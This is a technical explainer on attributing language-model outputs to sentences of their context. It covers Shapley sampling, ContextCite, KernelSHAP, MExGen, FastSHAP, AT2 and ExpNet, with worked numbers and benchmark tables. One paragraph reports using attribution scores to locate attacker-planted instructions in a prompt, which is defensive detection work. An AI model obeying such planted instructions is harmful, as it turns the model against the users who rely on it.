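Sampling methods run the model on contexts in which each source is either fully present or fully absent. They don't need gradients or embeddings interpolated between a sentence and an empty baseline, but they need many runs. The methods differ in which subsets of the sources they try and how they turn the results into scores.

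### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging each source's contribution over a random selection of orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw a random order of the d sources.
2. Start with the empty context and add the sources one at a time in that order, computing f after each addition.
3. Credit each source with the change in f when it arrived.
4. Repeat for M independent orders and average each source's credits.

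Three draws for the bridge prompt might look like this:

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, A, B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| D, A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C, A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.2 |

The exact values are 4/3 for A, B and C and 1.2 for D, so B's estimate is off because of which orders happened to be sampled. Each row still adds up to the correct total of 5.2 even when individual scores are wrong, because f rises from 0 to 5.2 along any order.

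All orders share the empty and the full context, so M orders take M(d − 1) + 2 forward passes. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses this procedure to decide which passages to drop from a context, and also reports computation on the order of M times the number of passages.

### The standard error of a sampled score

Let X be the amount that A adds to f in a random order. A adds 4 if it arrives before both B and C, which happens in a third of all orders, and otherwise it adds nothing. The mean of X is 4/3, and its variance is

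$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 4^2 - \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{32}{9}$$

The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.89. Averaging over M independent orders divides the variance by M, so the standard error of A's score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1.89}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With 100 sampled orders, the standard error is about 0.19. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so a typical interval would run from 0.96 to 1.70. D adds 1.2 in every order, so one sampled order is enough to get its exact score.

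An interval that wide can't settle whether A matters more than D, since their exact scores differ by only 0.133. For that gap to equal 1.96 standard errors,

$$M = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 1.89}{0.133}\right)^2 \approx 770$$

With 770 orders, A's interval still has only about a 50% chance of lying entirely above 1.2, because A's estimate falls below its true value about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,570 orders.

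Sampling is unnecessary for four sentences, because evaluating all 16 subsets gives the exact Shapley values in 16 forward passes, while the 770 orders take more than 2,300. But enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of sentences grows. Ten sentences have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, whereas sampling 100 orders of twenty sentences takes 1,902 passes. The number of orders needed for a given precision depends on how much a source's contribution varies from order to order, and not directly on the number of sources. Halving the width of an interval always takes four times as many orders.

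With a real prompt, the standard deviation is unknown and one has to estimate it from the same sample. This estimate can be badly wrong when a source rarely matters. If thirty sentences gave the date, A would add 4 only when it came first among them, which happens in one order out of thirty. About half of all runs with 20 orders would include no such order, so A's estimated score and standard error would both be 0.

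### A linear surrogate fitted to random ablations

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does not follow orders. It removes random halves of the context and fits a linear formula to the results:

1. Draw n ablation vectors, keeping each source with probability 1/2 independently of the others.
2. For each vector v, run one forward pass to find the probability p of the original response.
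3. Convert p to its logit, y = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Choose one weight per source and an intercept b to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

5. Report each weight w_i as the score of source i.

Step 3 uses the logit because it can take any value, whereas a linear formula for p could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The last term in step 4 makes this a LASSO regression. It penalizes every nonzero weight, so weights that do little to improve the fit become exactly zero.

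The result can be compared with the Shapley values if the formula is fitted to f itself, without the penalty. Because each source is included or left out independently, A's weight approaches the average of f with A present minus its average with A absent as n grows. A changes f by 4 only when B and C are both missing, which happens a quarter of the time, so its weight is 1. B and C also get 1, and D gets 1.2. Game theorists call this average difference, which counts all subsets of the other sources equally, the Banzhaf value. It is also the slope of the multilinear extension at the point where every source is set to ½, which for A is 4(1 − ½)² = 1.

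The intercept is 2, so the formula predicts f = 2 for the empty context and 6.2 for the full one, but the actual values are 0 and 5.2. It predicts a fall of 1 when A is removed from the full context, but f doesn't fall. It predicts a fall of 3 when all three date sentences are removed, but f falls by 4. No set of weights could match all of these values, because f isn't linear.

More copies make the problem worse. If r sentences give the date, each has a Shapley value of 4/r but a regression weight of 4/2^(r−1). For ten copies, these are 0.4 and 0.008. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.01, which with many ablations takes about 0.04 off each weight, so all ten sentences would score exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information.

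The logit also affects the scores. Adding D to a context that already has the date raises the probability from 27% to 91%. That is a gain of 1.2 in log-probability but about 3.2 in the logit, which stretches differences between high probabilities. On the logit scale, the unpenalised weights would be about 1.3 for each date sentence and 3.0 for D. (The resemblance between 1.3 and the Shapley value is a coincidence.)

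### How 32 ablations can be enough

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations for a context with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine 98 weights and an intercept, but LASSO can estimate them from fewer if most of the true weights are zero. When each source is kept or dropped at random with equal probability, the number of ablations required grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter.

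To measure k, the team took statements that Llama-3-8B had written from news articles and Wikipedia pages. They removed each context sentence individually and counted it as relevant if the statement's probability changed by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long contexts. But this leave-one-out test may miss information that the context repeats.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The Wikipedia contexts had 166 sentences on average. For each sentence of each response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out effects, average attention weights, gradient norms and the similarity between source and statement. They measured the top-k drop, which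 is the fall in log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring sources, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of random ablations.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both measures, and using more ablations, up to 256, could improve it further. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite. When the sources were single words, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and because words interact more strongly.

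They also used the scores to look for an instruction that an attacker had planted in the context. The planted text ranked first in 90 of the 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini it ranked first in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, though each of those test sets had only about 20 examples. The same set of ablations can be used to score every statement in a response, because each forward pass gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens.

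These results concern sources with large effects, and finding those takes far fewer samples than ordering sources with similar scores.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to random ablations, as ContextCite does, but its target is the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that one can obtain Shapley values from a least-squares fit by giving each subset the right weight. For a subset with |v| of the d sources, the weight is

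$$\pi(v) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

With four sentences, every subset of one or three sentences has weight 1/4 and every pair has weight 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full context, which forces the formula to give the exact value of f for both. The scores must then add up to the difference between them. The sixteen values of f for the bridge prompt yield different scores depending only on these weights:

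| Weighting of the 16 subsets | A, B, C (each) | D | Predicted f, empty | Predicted f, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Shapley kernel | 1.33 | 1.2 | 0 | 5.2 |

When there are many sources, KernelSHAP draws subsets at random, with probability proportional to π. Each sampled subset helps to estimate all the Shapley values at once (*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, 2024). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that penalised regression gave much more accurate Shapley values than averaging over sampled orders. Its tests used two decision trees, one with 10 features and one using 3 of 100.

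The regression makes errors harder to analyse because its solution combines two random quantities: the measured values of f and a matrix recording which sources appeared together. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built an unbiased version by replacing the sampled matrix with its exact expected value, and proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset. The original version had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased one, so they recommend it although its theoretical guarantees are weaker. They also suggest pairing each subset with its complement to reduce the variance.

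KernelSHAP is good at estimating Shapley values but worse than ContextCite's uniform sampling at finding the sentences whose removal has the largest effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced uniform sampling with the KernelSHAP estimator, the top-k drop was consistently smaller, particularly with few ablations. The two methods sample very different contexts. For 98 sentences, about a fifth of KernelSHAP's draws contain a single sentence or all but one, while about 95% of ContextCite's contain between 39 and 59.

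### More samples do not change the target

Taking more samples reduces the noise in a score but doesn't change the quantity the method estimates. For the unpenalised regression on the bridge prompt, the difference between f and the fitted line has a variance of 1, so A's weight has a standard error of about 2/√n with n samples. The table compares this error with that of permutation sampling.

| Orders or ablations | A by permutation sampling | A by unpenalised regression |
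|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 1.00 ± 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.33 ± 0.19 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| 770 | 1.33 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. At 32 samples the two estimates could easily be mistaken for noisy versions of the same number, but at 10,000 they are clearly different. The methods also rank A and D differently. The difference between D's and A's regression weights is 0.2, with a standard error of about 2.83/√n, so separating them by 1.96 standard errors again takes about 770 ablations. One could therefore conclude from 770 orders that A outranks D, and with the same confidence from 770 ablations that D outranks A.

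The regression formula also helps explain why ContextCite can use small samples. With the same noise, detecting a gap of 1 between two sources would take only about 31 ablations.

Published checks of accuracy usually compare sampled scores with the exact values they estimate. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this for simulated economies in which four language-model agents acted over five time steps. This gave 20 actions to score, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores typically exceeded 0.99, averaged over ten runs. Sampling worked here, but cosine similarity can be high even when rankings differ. The Shapley values and regression weights for the bridge prompt also have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but they rank different sentences first.

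### Scores from text alone

Permutation sampling and ContextCite need the probability of a fixed response, which isn't available from commercial models that return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution in that setting as still "largely unexplored". The usual approach is to generate a new response for each altered prompt and measure how much it resembles the original response.

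*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) measures resemblance by word overlap. It turns each response into a TF-IDF vector, a list of word counts that gives common words less weight, and computes the vector's cosine similarity to that of the full prompt's response. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it minus the average over those that do not. The prompts include every version with exactly one token missing and a random sample of other subsets of the tokens.

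This difference of averages is not a Shapley value, although TokenSHAP is named after Shapley values. If f for the bridge prompt replaces the similarity, averaging over all sixteen subsets gives the regression weights (1, 1, 1, 1.2). Averaging over only the four prompts with one sentence missing gives sentence A a score of −0.4, because f averages 4.8 in the three prompts that contain A and is 5.2 in the one that doesn't. The choice of subsets therefore affects the quantity being estimated as well as the noise. Word overlap also ignores word order, so D would get no credit for producing "12 May" rather than "May 12".

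Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words lower scores than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores that Llama 3 gave when asked directly, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so their 0.017 suggests that the comparison is noisy, and TokenSHAP's lead over random scores (0.016) is about as large.

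### Long inputs and MExGen

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method designed for summaries and for questions about a document. It also works with models that return only text. Users can choose among several functions that turn a response into a number. One uses the average log-probability of the original tokens, when the model provides it. The others compare the new text with the original by the similarity of their embeddings, by BERTScore (which matches words by meaning in context), or by whether one text implies the other.

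The choice among these functions affects the attribution scores. In one test on news summaries, scores based on BERTScore had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with scores based on log-probability. In a test on question answering, the average was 0.47. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available.

For long inputs, MExGen first scores large units such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of units again. If a document has 50 sentences of 20 words each, and each unit requires five model calls, scoring all 1,000 words takes 5,000 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 250 calls, and splitting the top three into words leaves 47 sentences and 60 words, which take another 535, for a total of 785.

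The scores at each level can come from leave-one-out effects or from two sampling methods that keep the number of calls proportional to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear formula to five or ten altered inputs per unit and removes at most a small number, K, of units at a time. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values using only nearby units, with a similar limit. Removing so few units changes what C-LIME estimates. If K were 2 for the bridge prompt, every sampled context would still contain the date. The fitted weights would then equal the leave-one-out effects, 0 for A, B and C and 1.2 for D, no matter how many contexts one sampled. MExGen is also unlikely to split a passage further if it scores zero for this reason at the coarse level.

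Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these variants with PartitionSHAP, a Shapley method that scores spans of text, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls. They removed the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in output. Higher numbers are better, but rows with different output functions are not comparable.

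| Dataset | Model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
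| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

XSUM and CNN/DM are news summaries, and SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs. All three MExGen variants beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the better sampling variant, although it needs only one call per unit. One likely reason is that the test removes at most a fifth of the text, so methods that describe what happens near the full input score better.

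The scores also did better than the models' own explanations. Each model was asked to rank the parts of a news article by their importance to its summary. DeepSeek-V3 reached 13.5, close to C-LIME's 14.1, while the smaller Granite-3.3-8B reached 7.1, compared with 17.3 for C-LIME.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained a summary more faithfully and 35% preferred the log-probability version. But the participants had no way to check what had driven the model, so their judgements reflect how convincing the explanations looked.

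### What a confidence interval covers

A confidence interval for a sampled score describes how much the score would vary if someone drew new random subsets and changed nothing else. Calling a score "statistically robust" because its interval is narrow can therefore mean only that new subsets would change it little. Each interval also applies to only one source, so if 98 sources each have a 95% interval, about five of the intervals will miss the values they estimate, on average.

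The interval does not reflect errors in f itself. Suppose deleting D leaves awkward text, and the awkwardness alone lowers f by 0.5 whatever else is present. D would then add 1.7 in every order, and permutation sampling would report a score of 1.7 with a standard error of zero. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about KernelSHAP, whose correctness depends on how one defines the value of an altered input.

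Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of how deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining text: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. They also describe a response that gives a man's year of birth and then his age. The age depends on the context only through the year, which the model has already written. Because the earlier part of the response stays fixed while the context changes, the source of the birth date may get no credit for the age, and more ablations would only estimate that low score more precisely.

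A surrogate can also fit badly. Liaw and colleagues object that surrogate methods have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models and can fail when sources interact. Their own method has a guarantee for leave-one-out effects, provided that the model responds smoothly enough to partial removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing a surrogate's fit by holding back a few ablations and comparing their measured effects with its predictions. On the bridge prompt, this test would show the gap between the predicted 6.2 and the actual 5.2 if the full context were held back. It would not show the effect of awkward text, because the held-back contexts have the same kind of deletions as those used to fit the surrogate.

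## How does a learned attribution head work?

A learned attribution head is a module that learns from ablations of many examples and then scores new answers without further ablations. This is a form of amortization, which means doing a large amount of computation once so that each later calculation needs little.

The obvious way to train such a module is ordinary regression. For a prompt b, let a(b) be the exact scores and a(b; θ) the module's predictions, where θ stands for the module's adjustable numbers. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average of

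$$\|a(b;\theta) - a(b)\|^2$$

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for all but the shortest prompts, and training the head needs thousands of examples. FastSHAP avoids this problem by training without any target scores, while stochastic amortization trains on inaccurate scores that take little compute.

### FastSHAP

KernelSHAP relies on the fact that Shapley values minimise a weighted squared error over subsets of the sources. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, turned that squared error into the training loss of a neural network, which they call the explainer. They worked with classifiers, and each training step goes as follows:

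1. Draw an input, an output class and a random subset of the input's features. The probability of a subset is proportional to its weight in KernelSHAP.
2. Let the explainer predict a score for every feature.
3. Add the same amount to every score so that they sum to the difference between f for the full and the empty input.
4. Add up the scores of the features in the subset and compare the result with the measured rise in f from the empty input.
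5. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error.

Suppose the explainer predicts 1 for each of the four sentences in the bridge prompt. The scores sum to 4 but f rises by 5.2, so step 3 adds 0.3 to each. If the random subset is A and D, the predicted rise is 2.6 but the measured rise is 5.2, so the adjustment raises the scores of A and D and lowers those of B and C. Drawing B and C instead would have the opposite effect. No set of scores fits every subset. Even with the exact Shapley values, the predicted rise for A alone is 1.33 and the measured rise is 4, but at those values the adjustments cancel out on average. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the explainer that minimizes the loss outputs the exact Shapley values.

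On data about news articles, census respondents and bankrupt companies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy that FastSHAP reached in one pass of the explainer. The best sampling method, a refined form of permutation sampling, needed 200 to 500. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in about two seconds. KernelSHAP needed no training but took 454 minutes to explain the same number, so FastSHAP was faster overall only for more than about 1,500 images.

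Jethani and colleagues did not test language models, and their design cannot be applied to such models unchanged. Their explainer has one output per feature, which suits a census table with the same 12 columns in every row, but the number of sentences varies from prompt to prompt.

### Why noisy labels can suffice

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, kept the ordinary regression but replaced the exact scores with rough estimates. Take permutation sampling with a single random order. For sentence A it returns 4 in a third of cases and 0 in the rest, so it never returns the true value of 4/3. If the module predicts a, its expected squared error against these labels is

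$$\tfrac{1}{3}(4-a)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0-a)^2 = \left(a - \tfrac{4}{3}\right)^2 + \tfrac{32}{9}$$

The last term is the variance of the label, which doesn't depend on the module's prediction. The best prediction is therefore 4/3, even though every label is wrong by at least 1.33. More generally, if labels are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, the loss on noisy labels equals the loss on exact labels plus a constant.

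The module needs few labels per prompt because it can average over similar prompts. With 1,000 prompts built like the bridge prompt and one random order for each, the average label for A has a standard error of about 0.06. This works only if the module treats similar prompts alike, since a network large enough to memorise each label would reproduce the noise.

Training on more prompts doesn't average out bias in the labels. ContextCite's LASSO penalty takes about 0.04 off each weight when there are many ablations, and a module trained on such weights would learn scores that are 0.04 too low. Covert and colleagues tried a Shapley value estimator with a known bias and got poor results, as their theory predicts. Whether a label is biased also depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. Keeping each sentence with probability 1/2 gives unbiased estimates of A's regression weight, which is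 1, so a module trained on them will learn 1 rather than A's Shapley value.

Noise does slow the training down. For a linear module, Covert and colleagues prove that after T training steps the expected excess loss is at most

$$\frac{c_1 N + c_2}{T + 1}$$

where N measures the noise in the labels, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the features and on the size of the weights to be learned. When the noise dominates, doubling its variance takes about twice as many steps for the same guarantee. Very noisy labels can make training fail altogether.

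They tested the idea on an image classifier, with each image cut into 196 patches. The trained network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training labels were computed with roughly a tenth as many samples. With the same total computation, the network had lower error than KernelSHAP for every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP did about as well. The gains were smaller for Banzhaf values, the average differences that ContextCite's regression approximates, because the size of those scores varied widely between images.

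### AT2: one coefficient per attention head

AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, has no network of its own that reads the prompt. Its features are the language model's attention weights. For each attention head h, AT2 adds up the weight that the tokens of a source s receive, and averages the sum over the tokens of the answer Y:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} \mathrm{weight}_h(i, j)$$

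The score of the source is a weighted sum over all attention heads in all layers:

$$w_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, \mathrm{Attn}_h(s)$$

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 coefficients θ_h, one per head. The same coefficients are used for every source and every prompt, so their number doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

A hypothetical model given the bridge prompt has three attention heads. Head 1 attends to dates, head 2 to instructions about wording, and head 3 mostly to the start of the context, whatever it contains. The remaining attention goes to the question and to tokens outside the four sentences.

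| | A | B | C | D | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Head 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | |

The plain average gives A by far the highest score only because A comes first. When head 3's coefficient is zero, the scores match the regression weights of the bridge prompt.

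To find the coefficients for a real model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, draw 32 ablations that keep each token with probability 1/2. An attention mask hides the other tokens in every layer.
3. Measure the probability of the original answer under each ablation and convert it to a logit.
4. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens it keeps.
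5. Adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between the predicted and the measured values within each prompt.

The coefficients start equal, which is the same as averaging the attention weights. Training runs for 1,000 steps, each using 512 examples and one randomly chosen sentence from each answer.

Together, the 64,000 measurements can determine about a thousand shared coefficients. Each prompt has only 32 ablations, which are too few to determine a separate score for every token in, for example, a 500-token context without further assumptions. As in FastSHAP, training compares predictions directly with the ablation measurements and never computes target scores for an example.

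Because AT2's training uses correlation, its scores compare the sources of one answer with each other, but a score of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular change in log-probability. Over the 16 subsets of the bridge prompt, for example, the scores (1, 1, 1, 1.2) and (10, 10, 10, 12) both have a correlation of 0.73 with f, the highest that any set of additive scores can reach. Using correlation also keeps a prompt where every ablation has a large effect from dominating the training, which may avoid the difficulty that Covert and colleagues had with scores of varying size.

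### Tests on contexts and on reasoning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well AT2 attributes responses to their context, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries, questions that require several documents, questions about long Wikipedia articles, and web search queries. They also tested it on the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes before its final response, using questions about paragraphs and opinion questions on global issues. In these tests, the sources were parts of the reasoning, plus the context if there was one. The researchers left out examples where the model was still reasoning after 4,096 tokens.

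Each dataset supplied 400 examples, and every sentence of an answer counted as a separate output to explain. The measures were the top-5 drop and the LDS. AT2 competed with three kinds of scores:

- a ContextCite-style surrogate, fitted separately to each example with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations
- the average of all attention weights
- the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the token embeddings

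AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm, and it performed about as well as the surrogate did with many ablations. This was also true on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Scoring a new answer with AT2 takes less time than one forward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with the gradient norm, a simple saliency method, but not with integrated gradients, AttnLRP or GIM. AttnLRP and GIM improved greatly on input × gradient in Edin and colleagues' tests, so AT2's lead over saliency doesn't show whether it would beat the better gradient methods. Both measures also give higher scores to methods that predict ablations well, which AT2 was trained to do, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that these measures tend to favour methods based on leave-one-out effects.

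Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether removing low-scoring passages improves a model's answers. They used 4,000 examples from HotpotQA, where two of the passages given with each question contain the information needed for the answer and the rest are distractors. They kept only the passages with the highest scores, let the model answer again, and compared its answers with the correct ones. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. The AT2 coefficients in this experiment came from HotpotQA's own training examples, which may have given AT2 an advantage.

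### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had used attention weights as explanations for years before AT2, but others had argued against doing so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise two of the best-known criticisms, both from 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that the weights can often change considerably with little effect on the output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict this better.

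Attention weights can mislead for simple reasons. A weight of 0.6 on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to an attention head's output. A model also has many attention heads, which serve different functions. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal from a report on an American football game. One attention head in layer 19 concentrates on the lengths of the three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others attend to unrelated words. *RCStat* (2025) shows a similar case, in which the best attention head of a layer picks out the correct number, but the average over the layer also marks several unrelated tokens.

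AT2 identifies the attention heads whose weights predict the measured effect of removing text and gives the others little influence, rather than treating attention itself as an explanation. This addresses the finding that raw weights are unreliable well, since the coefficients come from ablations and one can check the resulting scores against new ones. It is less effective against the finding that weights can change while the output stays the same. If someone altered a model's attention weights without altering its answers, AT2's scores would change, although the effects of removing text might not. AT2 relies on a regularity in how a particular trained model uses attention. A single coefficient per head also can't correct for value vectors that differ in size from token to token.

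Another limitation, noted by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is that attention contributes to the model's whole distribution over next tokens, not specifically to the token it writes. In the bridge example, the model computes its attention weights before it chooses between "12" and "May" as the first token. AT2 would therefore give D the same score for either choice, even though removing D would make "12" less likely and "May" more likely. Gradient methods can distinguish the two choices by attributing the difference between their logits, as Yin and Neubig did. The problem is smaller for longer answers, because attention at later tokens depends on what the model has already written.

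### Learning from human judgements

An attribution head can also learn from human annotations. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet on texts in which annotators had marked the words that justify a label. ExpNet explains BERT-base, a small, older transformer that classifies text rather than generating it. BERT collects information about the whole text at a special classification token. For each ordinary token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers: the attention to and from the classification token in each of the last layer's 12 attention heads. It passes them through a hidden layer of 16 units to produce the probability that the token is important.

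Mihaila used three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), detecting ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). Only the hate-speech data came with human markings of the important words, so for the other two tasks Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples and people marked the test examples. In each test, ExpNet trained on two tasks and then marked the important words in the third. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked.

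| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 ± 0.024 | 0.468 ± 0.079 | 0.473 ± 0.007 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet has the highest score on all three tasks. On CoLA, however, its lead over the 12 other methods means little, because random marking also beats them all. ExpNet's 95% interval there, 0.389 to 0.547, only just excludes the random score. The other methods all score between 0.32 and 0.36. They may do worse than random because the rule for turning their scores into markings counted the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each CoLA sentence as important, which is nearly every token in a short sentence. When the test measured how well each method ranked the tokens, without a cut-off, some gradient methods did slightly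 better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

ExpNet learns from human markings, so it learns what Worledge and colleagues call corroboration rather than contribution. A reader asked to justify "12 May" would mark A, B and C and would probably ignore D. Human markings are therefore biased estimates of influence, and training on more of them would bring the module closer to the annotators but not to the model. Mihaila accepts this and describes the outputs as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". Mihaila prefers human labels because ablation produces unnatural text and a model can compensate for what is missing. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, most of all on hate speech, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance).

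### When two sentences have the same features

An attribution head can give different scores to two sources only if their features differ. Suppose that in some training prompts a single sentence gives the date, and removing it always lowers f by 4. In other prompts three sentences give it, as in the bridge example, so each has a regression weight of 1. If the features of a date sentence are the same in both kinds of prompt, the attribution head must give it the same score w. When the two cases are equally common, least squares minimises

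$$(4 - w)^2 + (1 - w)^2$$

and the solution is w = 2.5. This is too low by 1.5 for the unique sentence and too high by 1.5 for each copy. The three copies together score 7.5, although removing all of them lowers f by only 4.

More ablations would not help, because they reduce the noise in the labels but leave the average of 4 and 1 at 2.5. That score depends on how often each case occurs in the training data. If there are as many prompts with copies as without, there are three copied sentences for every unique one, and the score falls to 1.75. AT2's correlation loss would lead to a somewhat different compromise, because it depends only on scores relative to the other sources in the prompt. The head would still have to use one ratio between the date sentence and D, although the correct ratio is 3.3 for the unique sentence and 0.83 for a copy.

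Attention weights may reduce the problem, because weight given to one copy is not available to the others. Suppose an attention head that attends to dates gives the unique sentence a weight of 0.75 and each of three copies 0.25. If the two cases are equally common, the best single coefficient is 5.2, which gives scores of 3.9 and 1.3, close to the correct 4 and 1. But if the attention head puts the whole 0.75 on the first copy, A, that copy looks exactly like a unique sentence. A then gets 2.5 again while B and C get 0, even though removing sentences shows no difference between the three.

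It is unclear which of these patterns is typical of real models, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues report no separate test on repeated information. They do say that attention weights capture only first-order effects of ablations and miss interactions between tokens, and the effect of a copy depends on such an interaction. The model's own knowledge could cause the same confusion, because a sentence that repeats a fact learned in training may receive as much attention as one with new information, even though removing the repeated fact changes little.

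The attribution head's output doesn't indicate when this happens. A fixed formula produces the 2.5, and retraining on new ablations would hardly change it.

### New tasks and new models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on examples from the same dataset as the test and another on a generic dataset. For contexts, the generic data was the instructions in Dolly 15k that come with a context. For reasoning, it was AGIEval, a set of exam-style problems in law, logic and mathematics. The two versions performed similarly. The coefficients also worked when the sources were sentences, although training had used only single tokens. AT2 transfers more easily than an explainer that reads the input itself, because its coefficients describe what the attention heads do and don't refer to the subject of the text.

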